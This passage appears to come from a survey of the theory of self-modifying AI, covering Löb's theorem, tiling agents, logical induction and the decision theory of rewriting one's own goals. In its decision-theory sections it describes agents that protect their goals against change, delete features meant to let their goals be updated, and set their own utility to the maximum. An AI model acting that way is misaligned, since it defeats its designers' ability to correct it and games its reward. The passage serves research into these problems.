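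Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, traces the danger to the general statement □*P* → *P*. A reasoner that has proved that *P* is provable should be entitled to infer *P*. The general statement goes further because it implies that all proofs can be trusted, including proofs that use the statement itself. Line 6 of the table uses the statement before it has been established whether *L* or *P* is provable.

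The same failure can occur in systems that reason about beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies Löb's theorem to the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use as models of rational agents. If □ means "the agent believes", the proof in the table still works, provided that the language can express *L* and three conditions hold:

- An agent that believes *A* and believes that *A* implies *B* also believes *B*.
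- An agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, meets these conditions and adds an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes that it never believes a contradiction. It follows that the agent believes "if I believe a contradiction, that contradiction is true", because it believes the "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction, which the axiom rules out. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, fails more directly, because its axiom that whatever the agent knows is true has the form □*P* → *P*.

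Both logics are consistent when their language has no sentence like *L*. Ahrenbach objects that this makes them unsuitable for describing people, who understand such sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem. A self-modifying program could reason consistently by the rules of KD45 while its language was too limited to express *L*, and then become inconsistent after extending the language, without changing any of its rules.

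### Errors that never produce a contradiction

If a rewrite leaves a system inconsistent, the system can detect the error by deriving a contradiction. But a rewrite can also leave a system consistent and wrong, with no contradiction to reveal the error.

Almost all mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If they are right, the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, yet adding it to Peano arithmetic produces no contradiction. If it did, Peano arithmetic would refute the axiom and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

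The new system includes the statement that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Yet for 1, 2, 3 and every other number we check, calculation within the system correctly shows that the number encodes no such proof. None of these results refutes the general statement, because a larger number could always encode the proof.

The error can still ruin the system's behaviour. Suppose a delivery planner reasons with these axioms and considers a new version of itself that first searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and, once it finds one, plans every delivery perfectly. The planner can prove that the search will end, so it approves the new version without ever contradicting itself. The new version then searches for ever.

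A Gödel machine with these axioms could make the same switch. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak for a machine with no limit on its lifetime. The machine could prove that the endless search has higher utility than carrying on when it actually has lower utility. A fixed lifetime of, say, a million steps prevents this error, because a finite calculation can then settle whether the search ends in time, and a consistent system that can carry out that calculation cannot also prove the wrong answer. But consistent axioms can also misdescribe the hardware, for instance by giving the wrong duration for an instruction, and a short lifetime does not prevent that. The theorem needs axioms that are sound, at least for the statements that determine whether the machine switches.

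### Rules that can grow safely

A system can also strengthen its axioms again and again without going wrong. In work that he published in 1939, Turing studied what happens when a system repeatedly gains the very statement that Gödel's theorem says it cannot prove. Let *S*₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ + "*S*ₙ is consistent".

If *S*ₙ is sound, it is also consistent, so the added statement is true and *S*ₙ₊₁ is sound. By induction, every system in the series is sound, and each proves something the previous one could not.

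The series can continue past all the finite stages. We can combine *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on into a single system, *S*_ω, add the statement that *S*_ω is consistent, and carry on from there. Turing showed that if every number passes some mechanical test, then some series of this kind proves that fact one step after *S*_ω. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, some such series proves it at that step. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that series that add a stronger principle can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Under this principle, if the previous system proves *A*(0), *A*(1), *A*(2) and so on, then *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*.

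These results don't provide a machine that can settle every question of arithmetic. To go past the finite stages, we need a program that lists the axioms of all the earlier systems. Many programs do this correctly, and which one we choose affects what the next stage can prove. In general, finding a choice that lets us prove a given statement, and knowing that the choice is legitimate, is no easier than finding out whether the statement is true. A closed machine makes all its choices by one fixed program, so a computer could list everything the machine will ever prove. If the machine stays sound, Gödel's theorem implies that some truths of arithmetic are missing from that list.

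Turing's procedure never harms a sound system, but it can make an unsound one contradict itself. Suppose the series starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent. The first upgrade adds the statement that the system is consistent, which produces a contradiction. A test for contradictions would have found nothing wrong before this rewrite, and the error would have stayed hidden if the system had never changed.

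### Trusting a successor

A system that must prove each successor sound before adopting it can't move up Turing's series. *S*₀ cannot prove that *S*₁ is consistent, because that would also prove its own consistency. Moving from *S*₀ to *S*₁ is safe, but only someone who already accepts that *S*₀ is sound has grounds for saying so.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described this difficulty in a paper on self-modifying AI and called it the Löbian obstacle. Weaver illustrates it with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same system *S* that the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved *P*, which would permit some action. The machine can conclude that *P* is provable in *S* (□*P*), but Löb's theorem prevents it from inferring *P* from □*P* in general. It therefore has to check the assistant's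 proof line by line, even though it has already concluded that *P* is provable.

Weaver shows that the obvious repair, letting the machine act on □*P* whenever it could act on *P*, does not go far enough. Let *A*(*n*) be the statement that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in *S*. *S* can prove that each *A*(*n*) is provable, because either *n* encodes no such proof and a calculation confirms this, or it does encode one and *S* is inconsistent and proves everything. But *S* cannot prove that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*, because that would prove its own consistency. The machine can therefore prove that every case is provable, but the repair still doesn't allow it to act on the general claim.

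The obstacle is more serious when a successor will act by itself. Suppose that each version of an agent acts only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Before building a successor, the current version must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal, without knowing what that will be. It can rely on the successor having first proved that the action achieves the goal, but it must also show that what the successor proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, Löb's theorem rules out proving this.

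The agent can still approve successors that use weaker systems. Let *R*₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each *R*ₖ₊₁ consist of *R*ₖ plus the axioms that whatever *R*ₖ proves is true. An agent that uses *R*₃ can approve a successor that uses *R*₂, which can approve one that uses *R*₁, which can approve one that uses *R*₀. The last agent cannot approve any successor that reasons with Peano arithmetic. Each rewrite uses up one level, so a system that starts with a thousand levels can rewrite itself a thousand times, and it can prove less after each rewrite, though it never contradicts itself.

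The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. But a faster searcher also makes later rewrites happen sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are beneficial. The machine would have to show that the statements its searcher will prove about those rewrites are true. A closed machine with a fixed lifetime could in principle avoid the problem by simulating the rest of its lifetime with and without the change, but the simulation would take far more time than the change could save.

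Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify building the next and none falls below a chosen strength. One of them, parametric polymorphism, uses a number κ whose value the axioms do not specify. As long as κ is above zero, each agent accepts whatever its successor proves about κ, with κ replaced by κ − 1. The number falls by one at every step, like the levels in the *R* series, but every agent can have the same axioms because none of them knows the number's value. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never learns anything about κ and can always approve a successor. Weaver calls the two constructions clever but nonstandard, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it.

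Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. One may infer from *P* that *P* is assertible, but no general rule allows the reverse inference. Weaver adds this notion to arithmetic and obtains a system that proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot infer that it is consistent from the assertibility of its consistency. Weaver then gives agents the rule that "*P* is assertible" licenses any action that *P* licenses. With this rule, the machine can act on its assistant's report and on the general claim about *A*(*n*). To let successors act by themselves, Weaver again needs to give each agent a number with no stated value, one larger than the next agent's.

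The proposal is safe only if the underlying arithmetic is sound. If it is, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or proves that a false statement is assertible. But Weaver shows that if the underlying system is Peano arithmetic plus the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It follows that every statement is assertible, so the agent would be permitted to take any action that some statement would justify.

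A simpler option is to keep part of the system fixed. Weaver suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* suggests studying learning algorithms with a "fixed meta level" because their good properties might be easier to prove.

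Demski and Garrabrant note that the results on trust between versions of an agent apply only to limited decision procedures, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Logical induction replaces proof with degrees of belief.

### Putting a task off for ever

Adding the missing trust as an axiom might avoid the obstacle. Version 1 would have an axiom that version 2's system is sound, version 2 would have an axiom that version 3's system is sound, and so on without end. No version has an axiom that its own system is sound, so the contradiction from the live file seems not to arise.

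Löb's theorem shows that this series is inconsistent too. Let *P* be the statement that every system in the series is inconsistent. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved *P*. Each system contains Peano arithmetic, so it would prove that its successor is inconsistent. But each system also includes the statement that its successor is sound, so it would contradict itself, and *P* would be true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves *P*, then *P*". By Löb's theorem, it proves *P*. Since what Peano arithmetic proves is true, every system in the series is inconsistent.

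More cautious axioms can avoid the contradiction, but they may still be false. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and put tasks off forever because they can always do them later. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose a system must press a button once, on any day. Each day's version must press the button unless it can prove that the button will get pressed later. Monday's version reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Monday's version assumes that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and leaves it alone. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so the button never gets pressed.

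The system meets no contradiction on any particular day, because a day without a press doesn't disprove the claim that the button will be pressed later. Similarly, a failed search doesn't disprove the claim that a proof of 0 = 1 exists. After watching the system for ten thousand days, an inspector would find the task undone but could not show that any version's belief was false.

A deadline prevents endless delay. If some version of the agent has to press the button by Sunday, the version running on Sunday can't leave it to a successor. The loss of strength caused by the Löbian obstacle, though otherwise a drawback, has the same effect in the *R* series, because the levels fall until an agent uses *R*₀, and that agent cannot approve a successor of the required kind.

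### A prover that replaced its own checker

Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but they do not imply that a system that reasons about itself will become unstable. They apply just as much to a system that never changes. Giuseppe Peano published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889, and nobody has derived a contradiction from them since, although the modern version cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because Gödel's theorem implies that any system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

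The theorems limit the grounds on which a system can approve a rewrite. If its successor's logic is as strong as its own, the system cannot prove that everything the successor proves is true, so it cannot approve the successor on that basis. But it may be able to prove that the successor accepts only statements that the original could have proved.

The theorem prover Milawa works in this way. Jared Davis built it at the University of Texas at Austin in the 2000s. Milawa starts with a small proof checker that accepts only elementary steps. A user can replace it with a checker that accepts larger steps, but the current checker must first accept a proof that, for every statement *P*,

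if the new checker accepts *P*, then □*P*,

where □*P* means that the original checker would accept some proof of *P*. Davis replaced the checker several times in this way, and the later checkers accepted in one step what would have taken the original a very long series of steps. The condition never mentions whether *P* is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it.

Milawa's method depends on the soundness of the original system. If that system were Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", it would prove □*P* for every *P*. Any new checker would then meet the condition, including one that accepts every statement. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis ruled out this sort of failure for Milawa by using a different theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of code in its core follow that logic. They combined this with earlier work on the software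 underneath to show that the machine code prints only true theorems. HOL4 cannot certify itself either, but the designers of a closed system can do such a proof before the system starts. If every later change must meet Milawa's condition, the guarantee extends to all later versions of the checker.

Davis wrote Milawa's new checkers and guided the proofs, so Milawa was not a closed system that improved itself. Replacing the checker made proofs shorter but, unlike the steps in Turing's series, did not let the system prove anything new. The guarantee covers only which statements the system accepts, so a program that used Milawa to prove facts about delivery routes could still use those facts to pursue the wrong goal.

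Recent designs for AI agents accept changes on weaker evidence than proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent with a frozen base model. The agent may change only a small add-on to that model and the software around it. Each change needs a statistical certificate, which counts against a fixed error budget. Just as Milawa's original checker limits its later ones, the base model limits what any change can achieve, because the certificate checks can only select among behaviours that the model already produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces its proofs with test scores.

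## Beliefs that change by reasoning alone

A proof-based system treats a statement as open until it finds a proof or a refutation. A system that has to act can't always wait for one, so it also needs degrees of confidence in statements it hasn't settled. Its confidence shifts as it works out more consequences of its existing beliefs, even if it receives no new information.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A reasoner that hasn't computed the digit might give this claim a probability of 10%. A rough calculation that leaves only 6, 7 and 8 possible would raise the probability to about a third, and the full calculation would move it to 0 or 1. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. In slides, Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it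 with uncertainty about a throw of a ten-sided die. The probability of throwing a 7 stays at 10% however long one thinks, but the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might be 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day's and 0 after unlimited thought.

Standard probability theory does not allow such changes. It requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any conditional with a true second half is true. The reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner changes its probabilities only when it observes something, so inside a closed system its beliefs would never change. Any real program has limited computing time, so its beliefs will change as it reasons.

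More reasoning doesn't always bring a belief closer to the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, estimate how many pairs of primes up to a large number *N* differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A random number in that range is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs. But the two are related. If *x* is an odd prime, for example, *x* + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for one divisor after another gives:

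| Divisors taken into account | Estimate, as a multiple of *N*/(ln *N*)² |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.50 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.37 |
| All primes | 1.32 |

The last figure is a conjecture that agrees with the counts so far. If it is right, the first correction moved the estimate from 24% too low to 51% too high, although the reasoning behind it was valid. Christiano and colleagues expect that even the best method of this kind will sometimes give worse estimates after a valid argument. The same assumption of independence also gives probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until one notices that one number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

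A closed reasoner's beliefs can therefore get worse for a while even if no step in its reasoning is faulty. Whether the beliefs are unstable depends on whether such errors eventually disappear.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A system that rewrites itself also needs beliefs about its own beliefs, because it has to judge what later versions will think. These beliefs can't all be exact. Let *G* be the sentence "my probability for *G* is below 50%", and suppose the system always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for *G* is below 50%, it knows *G* is true and has to raise the probability to 100%. If the probability is 50% or more, it knows *G* is false and has to lower it to 0%. No probability is stable, and a system that kept correcting itself would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

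In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this, which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their reflection principle lets a reasoner know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. Write Pr(*A*) for the probability that the reasoner gives to *A*. For every sentence *A* and all fractions *a* and *b*,

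if *a* < Pr(*A*) < *b*, then Pr("*a* < Pr(*A*) < *b*") = 1.

A reasoner that gives the claim about π a probability of 10% is therefore certain that this probability lies between 9% and 11%, and between 9.999% and 10.001%. The principle doesn't make the reasoner certain that the probability is exactly 10%.

This small gap avoids the paradox. A probability of 49% for *G* would lie between 48% and 50%, so the reasoner would be certain that it was below 50%, and therefore certain of *G*. A probability of 51% would lie between 50% and 52%, so the reasoner would be certain that *G* was false. At exactly 50%, every interval the principle covers extends both above and below 50%. The reasoner can then remain unsure whether its probability is slightly below 50%, and assign 50% to both that possibility and *G*.

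MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive consistent system can define truth for its own sentences. The loophole is of limited use because the proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no algorithm for computing it. No algorithm can compute such an assignment to arbitrary accuracy, because it gives probability 1 to every statement that arithmetic proves and 0 to every statement that it refutes. Computing it would therefore make it possible to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this without error. The assignment also describes a reasoner that has finished thinking, so it doesn't show how beliefs should change during reasoning.

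### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction covers beliefs that are still changing, and it includes an algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 10% for the claim about π means the reasoner will buy or sell that claim's share for 10 cents. A theorem prover lists more theorems every day. The prover is a fixed checker, so the arrangement can run as a closed system.

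Other programs, called traders, bet against the reasoner. The number of steps a trader may run on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Without this limit, a trader could compute any digit of π, and the reasoner would need the correct value of every digit immediately to avoid losing money.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit, where "possible" means not excluded by the theorems listed so far. If the reasoner prices each of the ten claims that the 87,653rd digit is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 at 12 cents, a trader that sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe only $1, because exactly one claim is true. Until the prover has listed that fact, the definition treats it as possible that all ten claims are true and the trader owes $10. Afterwards the sale is certain to gain 20 cents,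 and a trader that repeats it every day gains without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no permitted trader can exploit.

The algorithm that achieves this combines the traders into one and sets prices that limit the combined trader's gains. On day *n*, it runs the first *n* traders on a list that includes every permitted trader. It scales down any trade that could take a trader over its budget, then adds the trades together, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. However many days pass, the total gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

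Such prices exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to them. Suppose *G* is now the sentence "today's price of *G* is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change smoothly from buying to selling must have a price at which it does neither. Given a new sentence of this kind each day, a logical inductor learns to price these sentences ever closer to 50 cents, until no trader can tell which side of 50 cents the price is on.

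### What holds in the long run

For every sentence *A*, the price on day *n*, Prₙ(*A*), approaches a limit, Pr_∞(*A*), as *n* grows. If the price of some sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. It would gain 20 cents each time and never risk more than the price of one share. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, such swings have to stop.

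The limiting prices are also coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends up at 1 and every refutable statement at 0. If the axioms imply that *A* and *B* are not both true, then

Pr_∞(*A* or *B*) = Pr_∞(*A*) + Pr_∞(*B*).

The price of the claim about the 87,653rd digit of π ends up at $0 or $1, because a finite calculation settles it. The price of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up somewhere in between. Prices can also become reasonable before proofs are found. For example, the *n*th claim in a series might be that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit is too far out for the reasoner to compute by day *n*. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

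All this assumes only that the axioms are consistent, not that they are true. If the theorem prover works from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the market price of that axiom converges to $1, and nothing in the system corrects the error because the prover uses the same axiom.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its probability today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it expects to give the claim about π a probability of either 5% or 15% tomorrow, with equal chances, it should give the claim 10% today. Matching this average is too weak a condition to count as trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives *A* a probability of 50% and expects to find out whether *A* is true and then believe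 the opposite. The average of its expected later probabilities is 50%, as required, but the reasoner would be foolish to rely on them.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

Pr_now(*A*, given that Pr_later(*A*) > *p*) ≥ *p*.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later assign the claim about π a probability above 95%, it assigns the claim at least about 95% now. The corresponding statement about proofs is □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable, then *P* is true), which Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving in general. The probabilistic version avoids this difficulty because it holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks over time, and because it blurs the probability cut-off. With a sharp cut-off, it would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 50%", because a reasoner that knew its later probability would be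 50% or more should conclude that the sentence is false.

### What can happen in the meantime

These theorems put no limit on how bad the beliefs can be at first. They still hold for a program that prices every sentence, including contradictions, at $1 for a million days and only then starts to follow the algorithm. This is because traders can make only a finite amount of money in those million days, even if it is a large amount.

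Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable formula can give a general deadline for prices to converge, for any logical inductor, however efficient. Their argument supposes a formula that gives, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a price outside its margin after the deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search ends. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so it misses the deadline for some small margin and the second search ends. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so the formula can't be computable.

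A record of past predictions can't replace a deadline, because good probabilities can look bad for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether some distant digit of π is even. If the reasoner can't predict the digit, 50% is a sensible probability for every claim. But its probabilities would look far too low to an inspector after a block of a billion true claims, and far too high after a longer block of false ones.

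The algorithm is also extremely slow because it finds its prices by trying one candidate after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that a closed reasoner's beliefs can settle, but not how incoherent an actual system would be after a year of thinking by itself.

### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

A self-modifying system has to trust what its successor will do as well as what it will believe. A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, so designers have to add a decision rule that turns its probabilities into choices. An agent has the tiling property if its decision rule approves successors that share that rule and the agent's goals. The self-trust theorem doesn't establish this property, but it helps prove something similar in a restricted case.

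In that case, an agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever. Its utility function is a known formula that depends only on the sequence of choices, and the traders can see its past choices. At each step it picks the option with the higher expected utility, assuming it will keep choosing for itself afterwards. In the long run, it expects to gain nothing by handing, say, its next ten choices to another program, even after adjusting for the smaller effect of later choices on total utility.

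The proof works forward one choice at a time. The agent picks the option it expects to be better, so it expects its next choice to be at least as good as the other program's. Its expectations today match the ones it expects to have tomorrow, when it will again expect its own choice to be at least as good. Repeating the argument covers all ten choices. One assumption is that the agent expects about the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the option it actually chooses, and that this would hold even if its last few choices had been different.

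The result has little bearing on real successors, because the other program must produce its choices quickly and without observing its surroundings or the agent's probabilities. In effect, the agent trusts itself only on choices it could have listed in advance. It could not list the choices of a successor as capable as itself this way.

The number of choices must also stay fixed. Each additional choice depends on another approximate equality between expectations. If the agent keeps looking further ahead, it may add new equalities faster than the old ones become accurate. A swimmer in this position might be sure that steady swimming would get her to a distant island, yet stay on the beach because she doubts she will keep going at every stroke.

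If a later version of the AI has discarded information that the current version has, the later version's judgement is no longer a reliable guide to what the current version should do.

Because the formula for utility is known, the agent can calculate afterwards what the other option would have brought, which removes what may be the hardest part of the problem. An agent without the formula learns only from the options it takes, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about one it avoids. This is especially clear when an agent can rewrite its own code, because it has no experience of the results of a rewrite it has never made. In their 2025 tiling results, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport approach the problem through decision theory instead.

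### A fixed program with changing beliefs

"Logical Induction" shows that a closed system's beliefs can keep changing without outside correction and still become coherent in the limit. The system represents its beliefs as prices, and only these prices change, while the theorem prover, the list of traders and the method of searching for prices stay the same. In the self-trust theorem, the system's later beliefs are the prices that this same program will compute after running for longer, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a different program that replaces it.

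Suppose a self-modifying version replaced the slow search with a rule that reuses yesterday's prices. The price of the claim about π would stay at 10 cents even after the prover had listed the correct digit, and a trader could profit from the error every day. A fixed checker could prevent this, much as in Milawa, by accepting new code only with a proof that it computes the same prices as the old code. The system could then make itself faster and keep all the guarantees, but rewriting itself would not change its prices on any given day.

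## What decision theory says about changing one's own goals

Accurate beliefs let a self-modifying system predict what a rewrite would lead to, but whether it should make the rewrite also depends on its goals, which the rewrite may change. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, shows that an agent can keep its goals stable without a fixed checker if it foresees the effects of each rewrite and judges them by its current goals. The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly every time, and the effects of small departures from perfection can grow.

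### Why an agent would protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals from change. Suppose a delivery planner's goal is to minimize late parcels, and it considers a rewrite that would change its goal to minimizing fuel use. It predicts three late parcels a day if it stays as it is and twenty after the rewrite. It rejects the rewrite because it judges the outcome by its current goal, even though the rewritten planner would accept twenty late parcels.

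This argument doesn't depend on outside input, so it applies to a closed system as it stands. *Model-based Utility Functions* turns it into a proof. A policy there produces two things at each step, an action and the policy to use at the next step. If *u* is the utility of the present step and π′ is the next policy, the value of a policy π is

*v*(π) = *u* + γ *v*(π′),

where *v*(π′) is an average over whatever the agent might observe in between. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes utility count for less the later it comes. The agent considers every combination of an action and a next policy and takes the one with the highest value. If keeping its present policy is among the best options, it keeps it.

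This agent never replaces its policy. Because of the rule about ties, it would switch only to a policy with strictly higher expected utility, and such a policy would have to lead to a better choice at some later step. No such policy exists, because the present one already makes the best possible choice at every step.

The proof assumes that γ is constant. Otherwise an agent can want to change itself even though nothing new has happened. Suppose the planner counts everything after today at half its value. On Monday it prefers a benefit of 12 on Wednesday, which it counts as 6, to a benefit of 10 on Tuesday, which it counts as 5. On Tuesday it counts the 10 in full and the 12 still as 6, so its preference reverses. Monday's planner can foresee this, which gives it a reason to rewrite the planner that will run on Tuesday.

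Goal preservation doesn't correct false beliefs either. An agent can't use its own forecasts to find out whether a new prediction method is more accurate, because those forecasts come from its present method. It has to test the methods against past observations, and a closed system gets no new ones.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* shows that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's model, each action has two parts: an act in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and with a discount factor of γ the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. A closed system corresponds to a world with only one possible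 percept, which gives the agent no information.

The agent gives each action the value

*Q* = expected utility of this step + γ × expected value of the steps that follow.

The formula doesn't specify which utility function the agent applies or which policy it expects to make the later choices. The paper compares three ways to specify them.

| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to choose later |
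|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after the action | Either (the result is the same) |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have after the action |

The paper's example is a program that plays chess by typing moves. It receives a reward after each move, and at the start its utility equals that reward. It then discovers a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and playing on would bring an average reward of 0.6 a step, worth 6 in total. After typing the command, the program has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose its reward falls to 0.1 a step, worth 1 in total. If there is no penalty for typing the command, the three agents value their options as follows.

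| Agent | Playing on | Giving the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Gives the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Plays on |

The paper proves a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, setting its utility to 1 is always an optimal choice, because no policy can get more than 1 per step. Afterwards, it may care only about keeping that setting. In the chess story, the command works because of a bug in the text interface, but the theorem holds without one. If the designers let the agent edit its own goals, it will set its utility to 1 even when every instruction runs as written.

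The ignorant agent expects its present policy to go on choosing whatever successor it installs, so it gives the same value to two policies that differ only in that successor. It may therefore install any successor, including one that ruins it. The paper compares this to a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

The realistic agent never installs a successor that will act worse. Suppose its policy at some step makes the best possible choice by the original utility function. A successor that would choose badly after some percept would bring less of the original utility than the first policy, which is also available. The agent counts this loss, so it doesn't install that successor. The next policy therefore also makes the best choice, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof needs no rule for breaking ties, because all the successors that tie for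 best will act equally well.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations it will never reach. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) add that the theorem holds only with probability 1, so it could fail after a percept to which the agent assigned zero probability. This makes no difference if the agent gives every percept a positive probability, as the original model requires, or if there is only one percept, as in a closed system.

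### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on which rewrites it has made. A rewrite that slowed the planner down and so delayed its parcels would break this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, although no procedure can work this out for every program.

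The theorem doesn't protect features that the designers wanted but the utility function doesn't reward. One of these is exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries an option that looks worse in order to learn from it. If the delivery planner spends part of each day on random routes, it expects to lose a little utility, and a realistic planner may delete the feature. It may also delete a feature that lets its goals change as it learns what its users want. It would then keep its original goals, including any mistakes in them.

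Above all, the agent has to find the best option every time, but a real program has limited computing time and will sometimes choose an option that is only nearly the best.

### When choices are slightly imperfect

Tětek and colleagues keep the same model but relax this assumption. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the value of the option it takes is at most ε below the best available. For example, if γ is 0.9, the greatest possible value is 10, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 gives up at most a thousandth of that value.

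Self-modification can make this small loss grow. If the version running at step *t* will lose an amount δ from then on, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(*t*−1) δ as seen from the first step. The first version can accept it as long as the shrunken loss is at most ε. The loss at step *t* can therefore be as large as

ε / γ^(*t*−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which the agent loses everything. With these numbers, the limit is 0.026 at step 10 and 1.7 at step 50. From step 67 onwards it is the full 10.

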